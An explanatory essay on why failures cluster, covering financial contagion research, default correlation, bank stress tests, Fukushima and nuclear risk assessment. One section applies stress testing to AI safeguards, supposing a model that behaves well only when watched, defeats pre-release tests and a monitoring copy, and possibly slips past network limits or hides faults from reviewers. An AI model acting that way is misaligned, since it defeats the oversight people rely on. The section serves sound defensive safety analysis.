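A link that seems to strengthen in a crisis has three common explanations. A hidden shared factor, such as lax accounting across an industry, may push many companies towards failure at once. Contagion may spread the damage, as when one company's bankruptcy ruins its suppliers. Or the measured correlation may rise as a statistical illusion, although the link itself has not changed.

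The right response depends on why dependence appears to strengthen. Cutting the ties between companies stops contagion, but it does nothing about a hidden factor that affects each company directly. If the strengthening isn't real, the dependence measured in calm times is still correct, and a forecaster only needs to know how large the next shocks will be.

### The variance objection

In October 1997 the Hong Kong stock market crashed, and markets on other continents fell too. *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 1999) compared Hong Kong's returns with those of 27 other markets. The average correlation was 0.20 in the 21 months before the crash and 0.53 in the month after it began. The rise in correlation was statistically significant for 15 of the 27 markets, which counts as contagion by the usual test.

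Forbes and Rigobon objected that the correlation between two markets rises whenever the source market, where the shock starts, becomes more volatile, even if the other market responds to it as before. Suppose the correlation is 0.3. Its square, 0.09, is the share of the other market's variance that comes from the source market. If the other market's variance is 100 units, 9 come from the source market and 91 from the other market's own news.

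Now suppose a crisis doubles the size of the source market's swings, which quadruples their variance. The source's contribution rises from 9 units to 36, while the second market's own news still contributes 91. The source now accounts for 36 of 127 units, or 28 percent, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.53. In general, if the source's variance rises by a proportion δ (here 3):

measured correlation = ρ × √((1 + δ) ÷ (1 + δρ²))

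Forbes and Rigobon ran this formula backwards to remove the effect of volatility from the 1997 figures.

| Correlation with Hong Kong | Before the crash | During the crash | During the crash, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| South Korea | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Belgium | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| United Kingdom | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Average of all 27 markets | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

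After the adjustment, only Italy's rise was significant. Tests on the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the American crash of 1987 gave similar results. Forbes and Rigobon concluded that the markets had been closely linked all along. They used "contagion" to mean a strengthening of the links, so their conclusion did not deny that Hong Kong's crash had spread through existing ones.

Their test could easily have missed a real strengthening, though. It relied on one month of trading, and the standard errors of the adjusted crisis correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. The adjusted correlation rose in 18 of the 27 markets, but even Spain's rise from 0.21 to 0.58 was not statistically significant. The adjustment also assumes that no hidden shared factor affects both markets and that the second market does not affect the source. Forbes and Rigobon cited preliminary work suggesting that these assumptions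 made little difference, but Rigobon concluded in a later review, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, that no single technique fully solves the problem.

Even if the link never changed, a forecaster who carried the calm correlation of 0.3 into the crisis would underestimate the two markets' covariance by 44 percent in the example. Covariance measures how far their losses reinforce each other. The forecaster can still use the calm data to estimate how strongly one market responds to the other, but has to combine that with an estimate of how volatile the source market will become.

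### Markets that fall together

The variance objection does not explain why correlations should be higher in falling markets than in rising ones. In *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, Longin and Solnik (2000) looked for this difference in monthly returns from 1959 to 1996, pairing the American market with the British, French, German and Japanese markets.

Correlation can appear to rise in months of large market moves even when it is constant. Suppose two markets have normally distributed returns with a constant correlation of 0.5. If the months are split by the size of the first market's move, the correlation is 0.21 in the months of small moves and 0.62 in the months of large ones. Selecting months by the direction of the moves can instead make the correlation look weaker. A constant correlation of 0.8 appears to be only 0.48 in months when both markets are at least one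 standard deviation above average, and 0.24 when both are at least three above. A fair test therefore has to compare the real markets with what normal returns with a constant correlation would produce in the same selection of months.

The correlation between the American and British markets was 0.52 over all months. For returns more than 5 percentage points below the monthly average, it was 0.55, where a normal distribution would give 0.39. For returns more than 10 points below the average, it was 0.68. For returns more than 10 points above it, the correlation was 0.19, close to the 0.21 that a normal distribution would give. Averaged over the four pairs of countries, with cut-offs that Longin and Solnik chose to suit each market, the correlation was 0.51 for large falls and 0.12 for large rises.

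Extreme months were rare, and the British market fell by more than 10 points in only 19 months over 38 years. The difference between falls and rises was still significant for three of the four pairs, and Longin and Solnik say it does not depend on the crash of October 1987. They also simulated markets whose volatility changed over time but whose correlation stayed constant, and found that the correlation between extreme returns shrank to zero. Changing volatility alone therefore does not explain the pattern.

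Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, found the same asymmetry within the United States. They grouped shares by industry, size and other traits, and compared each group's weekly returns from 1963 to 1998 with the whole market's. When both were falling, the correlation averaged about 0.88, against the 0.76 that a normal distribution implies. When both were rising, the correlation was indistinguishable from what a normal distribution implies. Utilities and oil companies, which investors traditionally hold for safety, were among the groups with a significant asymmetry. The asymmetry was larger for shares that usually followed the market loosely than for those that followed it closely.

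Ang and Chen also measured how strongly each group responded to a given market move, which Forbes and Rigobon assume to be constant. In every industry, size and value group, the response was stronger when both the group and the market were below their averages than when both were above. This is evidence that the link itself strengthens, at least for shares within one country. *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, by Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman, reaches a similar conclusion for international markets with an estimator designed to avoid the bias.

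The variance objection is therefore correct about many published comparisons and probably accounts for much of the jump in 1997, but it doesn't account for the whole pattern. Stock markets are still an imperfect guide to whether companies fail together, because prices can fall together when investors panic together.

### More defaults than the observable factors explain

*Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) tested whether observable shared factors alone link borrowers' defaults, a version of the copula's assumption that only a shared factor does. Its data covered 2,770 American non-financial companies from 1979 to 2004, of which 495 defaulted.

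The study used monthly estimates of each company's chance of default, based on the company's debts relative to its assets, its recent share price, interest rates and the stock market as a whole. It then divided the 26 years into periods of unequal length, so that the estimates predicted the same number of defaults in each. A period with ten expected defaults might last several years in a boom and a few months in a recession. If the observed factors explain all the clustering, the number of defaults per period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

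| Expected defaults per period | Variance if the observed factors explain everything | Actual variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.1 | 2.0 |

Defaults clustered more than the observed factors implied, and the excess grew with the length of the period. A slow-moving factor missing from the estimates would produce this pattern, since its effect takes time to build up. Periods with many defaults also tended to follow one another. Adding industrial production growth to the estimates explained some but not all of the excess.

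The observed factors explained most of the correlation. Das and colleagues calculated that a Gaussian copula would need an extra ρ of only 0.01 to 0.04 to match the bunching of defaults, whereas other researchers had put the total ρ at about 0.14 to 0.20. Small additions to ρ can still matter a great deal to a senior investor.

Das and colleagues name contagion as one possible cause, giving the 1970 collapse of the Penn Central railway as an example. Another is that a default reveals a problem other companies already have. When Enron and WorldCom collapsed, lenders learned that company accounts might be less reliable than they had thought. This can look like contagion, because estimates of risk rise elsewhere after one default. But rescuing Enron would not have made any other company's accounts more reliable, while rescuing a railway might have saved the businesses that depended on it. The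 default counts can't separate these explanations, and Das and colleagues accept that observable factors they left out might be responsible for some of the excess.

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) then estimated a hidden factor from nearly the same data in *Frailty Correlated Default*. They call it frailty, a term from medical statistics for an unmeasured weakness. The factor drifts over time and raises or lowers every company's chance of default. If more companies default than the observed factors predict, then by Bayes' rule the hidden factor is more likely to be at a level that raises default risk.

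The estimates show defaults above prediction from 1986 to 1991 and below it in the mid-1990s. The factor's effect on the chance of default was about three times as large in 2001 as in 1995. Duffie and colleagues then considered a hypothetical portfolio, at the start of 1998, of the 1,813 companies in their data at that time. With the hidden factor, the model gave a 5 percent chance of more than 216 defaults in the next five years and a 1 percent chance of more than 265. The actual number was 195, a bad outcome but within the range the model allowed for. Without the hidden factor, the model would have given a negligible chance of reaching 195. Duffie and colleagues report that conventional estimates of extreme losses, at the confidence levels banks use, are too low by "a full order of magnitude".

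In one of their illustrations, about half of the extra risk came from the factor's future movements, which would affect every company, and the other half came from not knowing its value at the start. Even if the factor had never moved again, a lender in 1998 who misjudged its current value would have been wrong about all 1,813 companies in the same direction.

A hidden factor can also reflect other mistakes in a model. Duffie and colleagues did not model contagion, so their factor may include some of its effects. When they added the recent default rate as a possible proxy for contagion, the hidden factor still mattered. They also found that 25 years of data, with 496 defaults, was too little to establish much about how the factor changes over time.

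### Calm and crisis as separate states

One way to represent a link that strengthens is to assume two states of the world, or regimes, each with its own failure rate and its own dependence. If the world is in the crisis state for a fraction w of the time, then:

P(both fail) = (1 − w) × P(both fail in calm) + w × P(both fail in crisis)

Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and 5 percent of its power cuts happen in severe storms. In an ordinary power cut, each generator fails one time in a hundred, and the beta factor is 0.05. In a storm, rain gets into the generator room, each generator fails one time in five, and the beta factor is 0.5. The table applies Fleming's formula to each state, changing one input at a time.

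| What changes in a storm | Chance that both fail in a storm | Chance that both fail, over all power cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.059% | 0.059% |
| Only the beta factor rises, to 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.081% |
| Only the failure rate rises, to 20% | 4.6% | 0.29% |
| Both rise | 11% | 0.61% |

When the failure rate and the beta factor both rise, the hospital is about ten times as likely to lose all power as an engineer would estimate from ordinary power cuts. Storms cause 91 percent of the joint failures. In this example the higher failure rate adds more risk than the higher beta factor, so an engineer who corrected only the beta factor would miss most of the added risk.

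Across all power cuts on record, when one generator fails, the other also fails 31 percent of the time. That pooled figure is misleading because the rate is 6 percent in ordinary power cuts and 55 percent in storms. Wishart and colleagues wanted to keep this kind of ratio out of the reactor data.

Suppose the hospital's records cover 20 power cuts. There is a 36 percent chance that none of them happened in a storm. Data from more ordinary power cuts would make the estimate of 0.059 percent more precise, but would not improve the estimate for storms. Even if the engineer knew exactly how often storms come and how often both generators fail in ordinary power cuts, the overall chance of losing both could be anywhere from 0.056 percent, if they never fail together in a storm, to 5.06 percent, if they always do. That is a 90-fold range.

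The Gaussian copula avoids this gap by assuming that the same correlation, ρ, applies in mild and severe years. A bank can therefore estimate ρ from mild years and use it to calculate losses in a severe one. The result depends on the bell curve holding far outside the range of the data. A regime model drops that assumption, so the analyst has to get the crisis values from another source.

If the records include some crises, analysts can estimate the calm and crisis states together. Of the four kinds of model that Ang and Chen tried on American shares, those that switched between regimes came closest to reproducing the higher correlation in falling markets, though none reproduced it fully. In their example of an investor who ignores the regimes, two assets have a correlation above 0.5 in one regime and below 0.5 in the other, but she assumes 0.5 throughout. She therefore buys too many risky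 assets in the first regime. If the correlation in joint falls is 0.1 higher than she believes, using the wrong model costs her the equivalent of more than 1.2 percent of her wealth. Ang and Chen had 1,852 weeks of prices, including several severe falls. An analyst with records from a single calm decade could not have fitted the second regime.

### The generators at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. One was out of service for maintenance on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The other 12 started as designed, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, and only one kept supplying power.

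The surviving generator, at Unit 6, was air-cooled and stood above the water, as did the switchgear that carried its electricity to the reactor's equipment. Most of the others needed seawater for cooling and would have overheated even in a dry room, because the wave wrecked the shore pumps that supplied it. Two more air-cooled generators, which served Units 2 and 4, stayed dry but could not deliver power because the water had reached their switchgear in a basement. The surviving generator powered cooling for Units 5 and 6, which avoided fuel damage, while the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

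The tsunami was a shared factor that raised both the generators' failure rate and the dependence between their failures, and it acted as a lethal shock for nearly all of them. This was not contagion, because no generator's failure caused the next one. A plant that tests 13 generators every month collects more than 1,500 test starts in a decade, but all of them take place in dry buildings, so records of ordinary breakdowns could not have shown how strongly a tsunami would link the failures.

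The plant's owner could still have discovered much of the link beforehand. An engineer could have checked the height of the switchgear and the position of the seawater pumps against an assumed depth of water, without knowing how likely such a flood was.

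## Stress scenarios in place of correlation estimates

In 2009, bank supervisors adopted on a large scale the engineer's approach of checking defences against an assumed disaster. They supplemented their main credit-risk formula, which depended on a correlation, with a method in which they describe a severe recession and work out what each bank would lose.

### A correlation written into the rules

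A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners lose before its depositors and lenders lose anything. In 2004 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, agreed on rules that let banks calculate the capital for each loan partly from their own estimates of default risk. It explained the formula in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The formula is Vasicek's model with the shared factor set at −3.09, a level so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse:

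default rate in the bad year = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.09 × √R) ÷ √(1 − R))

Here p is the loan's ordinary default probability and R is the correlation, called ρ in the copula. The capital is the bad-year default rate minus p, multiplied by the share of a defaulted loan that the bank does not recover. The table leaves out an adjustment for length that applies to loans to companies and governments, and it assumes that p is 1 percent and that banks lose 40 percent of each defaulted loan.

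| Type of loan | Correlation R | Default rate in the bad year | Capital per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards and similar | 0.04 | 4.1% | $1.20 |
| Home mortgages | 0.15 | 11.0% | $4.00 |
| Large companies | 0.19 | 14.0% | $5.20 |
| Any loan, if R were 0.3 | 0.30 | 22.4% | $8.60 |

The banks estimate p, but the supervisors fix R. For companies, they derived R from default records in the G10 group of large economies, and it falls from 24 to 12 percent as the default probability rises. For households, the committee writes that it "reverse engineered" the correlations from historical losses and from the capital that large international banks had already calculated for themselves. It worked back from the banks' capital figures to the correlations that would produce them. If those banks had underestimated how closely mortgage defaults are linked, part of the error would have carried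 over into the rule.

The committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend on that loan alone, and essentially only models with a single shared factor have that property. As a result, a mortgage needs the same capital in a bank that lends across a continent as in one that lends in a single city. Supervisors were supposed to deal with the single-city bank separately. The committee also chose the strict one-in-a-thousand standard partly to protect against errors in the estimates.

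### Fixing the bad state

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million on mortgages and $100 million on credit cards, and in an ordinary year it loses $1 million on the mortgages and $4 million on the cards. To estimate its losses in a one-in-a-thousand year with a copula, an analyst needs to know how strongly the two kinds of loss are linked. In a stress scenario, the analyst instead assumes a recession in which unemployment reaches 10 percent and house prices fall by a quarter, then estimates that the bank would lose $4 million on the mortgages and $10 million on the cards, or $14 million in total. Both losses rise because of the same recession, so the analyst doesn't have to supply a correlation.

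The analyst must supply the loss rates. Estimating how many mortgages default when house prices fall by a quarter is easier than estimating a correlation in the extreme tail, because regional housing slumps provide some evidence. The estimate is still an extrapolation if the data contain no national fall of that size. A scenario also covers only the dependence that comes from the quantities it fixes. It would miss the hidden factor that Duffie and colleagues estimated, so a bank could lose far more than estimated even in a recession that matched the scenario exactly.

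### The American test of 2009

In February 2009 the US government announced that supervisors would test the country's 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the banking system. The Federal Reserve published the method in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Supervisors used two economic scenarios, a baseline that averaged three sets of professional forecasts and a "more adverse" scenario with a longer and deeper recession.

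| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

Supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each path. In the adverse path, the two-year ranges were 21 to 28 percent for subprime mortgages and 18 to 20 percent for credit card loans. A bank could use a rate outside the range if it had evidence that its own loans were different. Banks with more than $100 billion of trading assets also had to apply the market movements of late 2008 to their positions. More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists then checked the submissions against their own estimates and compared the banks with one another.

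The Federal Reserve published the results for each bank on 7 May, although bank examinations are usually confidential. In the adverse scenario, the 19 banks would lose $599 billion over two years. Their earnings, after additions to reserves, would absorb $363 billion, and the rest would come largely out of capital. Each bank had to finish 2010 with common equity, the most basic form of capital, equal to at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Ten banks fell short, by a total of $185 billion as of the end of 2008. Since then they had sold businesses, converted other kinds of capital into common equity and earned more than the scenario assumed, which reduced the final requirement to $74.6 billion, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America.

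Projected loan losses were 9.1 percent over two years, more than American banks had lost in any two years since 1921, including the worst of the Depression. Yet unemployment in the scenario was about 10 percent, against some 25 percent in the Depression. Much of the severity therefore came from the step that turned a recession into loan losses, and several banks complained that this step was harsher than the scenario itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained part of the reason in *SCAP More Adverse Scenario Historic Comparison* (2009). The supervisors had assumed that every category of loan would suffer its high loss rate at the same time, for two years running. This had no historical precedent, since different kinds of loan usually reach their worst losses at different times. The supervisors had used a deliberately pessimistic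 assumption about dependence instead of estimating it.

### What happened instead

The Government Accountability Office, an investigative arm of Congress, compared the scenario with the actual economy in its audit *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010). At the end of 2009 unemployment was 10.0 percent, slightly worse than the scenario's 9.7 percent, but house prices had fallen by 2.4 percent in a year, compared with 20.7 percent in the scenario.

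Losses diverged in the same way. The auditors halved the two-year loss rates to get a rough one-year figure and compared it with the 19 banks' average.

| Loan category | Adverse scenario, half of the two-year rate | Actual rate, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Second mortgages | 6–8% | 4.4% |
| Commercial real estate | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
| Loans to businesses | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
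| Other consumer loans | 4–6% | 4.1% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |

Credit card losses, which depend heavily on whether people have jobs, were as bad as in the adverse scenario, while property losses were about half as bad. Halving the two-year projection is crude because losses rarely arrive evenly. The OCC used the same method in a 2010 speech and concluded that overall losses were running far below the projection. No official source shows how losses over the full two years compared. The auditors recommended that the Federal Reserve publish that comparison. It never did, but they later closed the recommendation because it had begun to publish its yearly tests.

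The milder outcome doesn't make the scenario wrong, because it wasn't a forecast. The test was meant to make banks strong enough that investors would trust them, and the evidence that it did so is fairly good. American banks and thrifts sold $0.2 billion of new shares in the first quarter of 2009 and $62.9 billion in the second, mostly after the results came out. Nine of the ten banks that needed capital raised it privately, and only GMAC, which financed car loans, had to take the rest of what it needed from the Treasury. But the Treasury had promised in advance to supply capital to any bank that could not find it, and investors may have trusted that promise as much as the test results.

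### The yearly tests

The Federal Reserve has since made the exercise annual, and its results help determine how much capital each large bank must hold. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, said in an April 2012 speech that that year's scenario had unemployment reaching 13 percent, share prices halving and house prices falling by a further 21 percent. The test showed differences between banks that a single correlation for the whole industry could not have shown. Mortgage News Daily's *Loans Lead Presumed Losses under Fed Stress Test* reports that the 19 banks' projected loan losses over nine quarters ranged from 0.9 percent at Goldman Sachs to 11.4 percent at Capital One, a large credit card lender.

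The Fed's 2026 stress test covers 32 banks, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026). In the scenario, unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent (Reg Report, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). The fall in house prices is close to the roughly 27 percent fall in the adverse path of 2009.

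### A test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The United States had tied capital to a stress test once before, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, set part of their capital requirement with a simulated housing slump. In September 2008 the government had to take control of both companies. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call the test a spectacular failure. They studied its predictions of how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform and found two main faults. The regulator left the model and its parameters unchanged while the rule was in force, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

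A stress test can assume too mild a slump or underestimate the defaults that a given slump would cause, and these two errors multiply. To use invented figures, suppose a model fitted to carefully checked loans predicts that 2 percent of borrowers default when house prices fall by a tenth. Lenders then stop checking incomes, and the true figure becomes 6 percent. The test understates defaults threefold even if the regulator has chosen the right slump. If prices fall much further than the scenario assumes and defaults triple again, to 18 percent, the test understates them by a factor of nine. Both errors affect every loan in the same direction, so holding more loans does not protect against them.

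Correcting the scenario is easier than correcting the parameters. A regulator can change the assumed fall in house prices from 10 percent to 30 by editing one line of a document. To correct the parameters, it needs to notice that the loans have changed, and the defaults that would prove this may not occur until the slump.

### The wrong recession

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other in March 2023, and First Republic failed in May. Each had more than $100 billion of assets. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. The Federal Reserve then raised its main rate from near zero to about 4.5 percent in less than a year, the bonds lost value, and depositors rushed to withdraw.

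The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 both described a deep recession. Central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession, so short-term rates in the scenarios stayed near zero or fell back towards it, and long-term rates fell too. Bonds gain value when rates fall, so a bank with Silicon Valley Bank's portfolio would have made a profit on its bonds in either test. A more severe version of the same scenario could therefore have made the bank look even safer.

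None of the three banks was in the test anyway. It applied to holding companies, and Signature and First Republic had none. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had only recently grown past the size threshold and was not due to take part until 2024. To expose the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, the test would have needed both to include the bank and to use a scenario of rising rates.

### Whether to publish the models

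For most of the history of the yearly stress tests, banks have not seen the full equations. The argument for secrecy is that a bank that knew them could buy assets that the model treats as safer than they are. If many banks did this, they would own similar assets and lose money together where the model is wrong, so the test would create some of the dependence it is supposed to measure. CDO builders had already exploited Standard & Poor's software in this way.

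The argument for publishing supervisors' models is that supervisors make mistakes too, and that a bank should be able to challenge a model that determines how much capital it must raise. The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gives this argument little support. In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), an earlier paper on the same case, Frame and colleagues describe the test as fully disclosed, yet it still failed. But they attribute the failure to stale parameters and a mild scenario, so the case isn't evidence that disclosure led to gaming either.

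The Federal Reserve has moved towards publishing its stress test models. In October 2025 it posted a proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), and invited comments on its models and scenario design until 21 February 2026. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretting that the change had come "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". On 4 February 2026 the Fed finalized that year's scenarios, which differed little from the October drafts, although a staff memo records smaller shocks to some securities and commodities. The board also voted to keep each bank's stress-related capital requirement unchanged until 2027, when it can use models that take the comments into account.

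Under the proposal, the Federal Reserve would have to consult the public before making any material change to a model. This would guard against arbitrary changes, but it would also slow corrections to a parameter when lending standards slip. Failure to correct a parameter was half of the trouble at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

### Reactors without their defences

After Fukushima, the European Union asked its nuclear operators to carry out stress tests. Under the method regulators agreed on in May 2011, operators had to assume that a plant's defences fail one after another, regardless of how likely that was.

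An operator first raised the assumed earthquake or flood step by step until something essential would break. Engineers call that level a cliff edge if a small further increase would make the outcome much worse. The operator then assumed that the plant had lost the electricity grid, then the emergency generators as well, then every other source of power except batteries. It also assumed that the plant had lost access to the river or sea that carries away the reactor's heat. At each stage it had to report how long the staff would have before the fuel was damaged, and what they could still do in that time.

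In October 2012 the European Commission reported that at four reactors in two countries, staff would have less than an hour to restore safety functions if the reactors lost all power or their means of cooling. It estimated that improvements across the EU would cost 10 to 25 billion euros. France ordered its plants to install a small set of extra-strong equipment, including another diesel generator for each reactor, that should keep working after everything else has failed.

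These tests had an advantage over the bank scenarios, which start from one cause, a recession, and cover only that cause. An operator who assumes that all the generators are dead does not need to list the causes. The answer is the same for a tsunami, a fire, contaminated fuel or a fault that nobody has thought of, provided the cause does no other damage. But a real tsunami also blocks roads and injures the people who are supposed to connect the spare pump. The tests excluded terrorist attacks, which governments discussed in a separate group.

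### Asking the same question of AI safeguards

The equivalent question for AI is which safeguards would still work if a particular cause defeated every safeguard vulnerable to it. Dung and Mai's table can be used to get a rough first answer, but a developer would need to ask this about its own system.

Suppose a company uses an AI model to write and run code on its internal network, with five safeguards in place. The stress scenario is that the model learned during training to behave well only when it believes people are watching.

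| Safeguard | What it relies on | In the assumed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training for good behaviour | The lessons having taken hold | Lost |
| Safety tests before release | The model acting the same in tests as in use | Lost |
| A second copy of the model that reviews the first one's work | The copy reporting honestly | Presumed lost, because it has the same flaw |
| Limits on network access | Software that the model can't change | Still works, unless the model finds a way through |
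| Engineers who approve each change | People spotting hidden faults in code | Weakened, because the model is now trying to hide them |

Suppose each of the five safeguards fails one time in ten in ordinary testing, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. If their failures were independent, all five would fail together one time in 100,000. In the assumed condition, the first three all fail. If the network limits still fail one time in ten, the engineers now miss half of the hidden faults, and those two failures are independent, harm gets through one time in 20. These figures are invented, but the table would be useful without them because it shows that the company's remaining protection depends on the network limits and the engineers.

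Some work on safety cases takes this approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to prevent it from smuggling out sensitive data. The argument does not depend on the agent having good intentions. A team of people acts as a hostile agent and tries to get data out of a copy of the working environment, and the company measures how often its protections stop them. This is close to the reactor question because it removes one of the defences, trust in the model's motives.

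The sketch relies on the claims that the team brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the protections work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from one to the other. The first claim is the hardest to defend. If the model can find attacks that the team can't, the test overstates how well every protection works at once. A credit stress test has the same flaw when its house-price path is too mild. Test results can also go stale, as the parameters did, since they may not hold for a successor model a few months later.

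### The odds of the scenario

A stress scenario describes how bad things would be in some state of the world, but the probability of that state has to be estimated separately. The Basel formula includes a probability, one in a thousand, but that figure is only as reliable as the bell curve the formula assumes. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tried to estimate the probability of its adverse scenario. It used the record of private forecasts since the late 1970s to estimate a roughly 10 percent chance that unemployment would be at least as high as in the scenario. Surveys of forecasters implied a chance of about 15 percent for the scenario's growth and unemployment together. The Fed also used the behaviour of house prices since 1900 to estimate a roughly 10 percent chance that they would end 2010 a tenth below the baseline.

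It gave no probability for all of this happening together. If two events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of both can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. The house-price figure already allows for the state of the wider economy, so the joint probability may be nearer the low end. The supervisors had therefore avoided estimating how loan losses depend on one another, but anyone who wanted to know how cautious their test was still had to estimate how unemployment and house prices depend on each other.

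Nobody has a comparable forecasting record for the condition in the AI table. Two companies could agree that their safeguards would fail one time in 20 if the model were feigning good behaviour, and still make opposite decisions about using it, because one thinks the model is as likely as not to be feigning and the other thinks the chance is one in a thousand. The scenario can't settle that disagreement, but it narrows it to how likely the model is to be feigning.

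Conditions that nobody writes down are harder to handle. The Federal Reserve's staff knew that interest rates could rise, but both severe scenarios they wrote before the 2023 bank failures were recessions with falling rates. A developer that tests its safeguards only against a deceptive model may miss an honest model that misunderstands its instructions, or an employee who switches off the monitoring to meet a deadline. The reactor method would help with some of these, because the developer would assume that the monitoring is off, without asking why, and work out how long it would take anyone to notice.

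## Dependence in the world and dependence in what we believe

A particular AI model either is feigning good behaviour or isn't. When two companies disagree about which, their probabilities describe what each believes about the model, not how often something happens. Dependence can also describe beliefs.

Two pumps in a damp room fail together more often than their separate failure rates imply, and an engineer can discover this by counting failures. This is frequency-based dependence, a fact about repeated events. Belief-based dependence arises when two estimates rest on the same unknown, so that learning about one should change the other. Estimates for two machines can be linked in this way even if neither machine affects the other.

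### Two valves with one unknown failure rate

Suppose a plant installs two identical valves of a new type, in separate buildings with separate crews. If the design is good, each valve fails one time in 1,000. If it is poor, each fails one time in 10. The engineers think the two cases are equally likely. In either case, the valves fail independently of each other.

The probability that a given valve fails is the average of 0.001 and 0.1, which is 0.0505. If the design is good, both valves fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If it is poor, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. The probability that both fail is the average of those two figures, about 0.005, which is nearly twice the 0.0026 obtained by squaring 0.0505. It is higher because one failure is evidence of a poor design. If the first valve failed, the engineers would become 99 percent sure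 that the design was poor, and the second valve's chance of failure would rise from about 5 percent to 9.9 percent.

The gap widens with more valves of the same type.

| Valves | All fail, multiplying the average rate | All fail, averaging over the two designs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.00013 | 0.00050 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.0000065 | 0.000050 | 7.7 |

For two valves, the excess is the variance of the failure rate, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. In their model the variance measures real differences between the inputs the programs receive, whereas here it measures our ignorance of the valves' true failure rate. No plant will therefore see joint failures at a long-run rate of 0.005, because over many thousands of demands the two valves will fail together either about one time in a million or about one time in a hundred.

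Engineers call this state-of-knowledge dependence. The standard reference is a 1981 article by George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan, *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*.

Testing removes this kind of dependence without changing either valve. If one valve works 100 times in a row, the chance that the design is poor falls from 50 percent to about 1 in 34,000, and the probability that both valves fail drops to about 1.3 in a million. Moving two pumps further apart might protect them from a shared flood, but moving the valves further apart would not help here, because they are already separate.

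Real equipment usually has both kinds of dependence. If a tenth of each valve's failures came from causes that disable both valves (a beta factor of 0.1), the probability of joint failure would be about 0.0071 with separate unknown failure rates and 0.0091 with a shared unknown rate. The hidden factor that Duffie and colleagues estimated from company defaults was a similar mixture.

### What the American nuclear regulator requires

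In the NRC's 2018 guide for plants seeking licence changes, the probability distribution for each failure rate represents the analyst's degree of belief about that rate, assuming the underlying model is correct. Computer programs usually carry this uncertainty through a risk assessment by repeatedly drawing a possible value for each rate and calculating the risk.

The NRC, citing Apostolakis and Kaplan, tells analysts to correlate the draws for all components that share a parameter. For the two valves, the program should draw one rate and use it for both, which gives 0.005 on average. Drawing a separate rate for each valve would pair a good valve with a poor one half the time, and the average would fall to 0.0026. In a 2017 report on uncertainty, the NRC allows analysts to omit this correlation only if they can justify treating its effect as negligible. EPRI, the electricity industry's research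 institute, has published companion guidance on the same correlation.

A factor of two can change what a plant owner has to show the NRC. If a change to the plant adds less than one in a million per reactor-year to the chance of core damage, the NRC will consider it without asking for the plant's total risk. Above that, the owner has to show that the total is below one in 10,000. To use invented figures, an owner might calculate an increase of 0.6 in a million with separate draws but 1.2 in a million with correlated ones. The NRC warns that these boundaries are approximate, and that which side of a boundary a plant is on cannot be settled by the numbers alone.

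The NRC deals with shared causes separately, by asking whether a change would introduce a new coupling factor or weaken a defence against an existing one. A plant could correlate its draws perfectly and still have a shared cause of failure, such as both pumps being in the same damp room.

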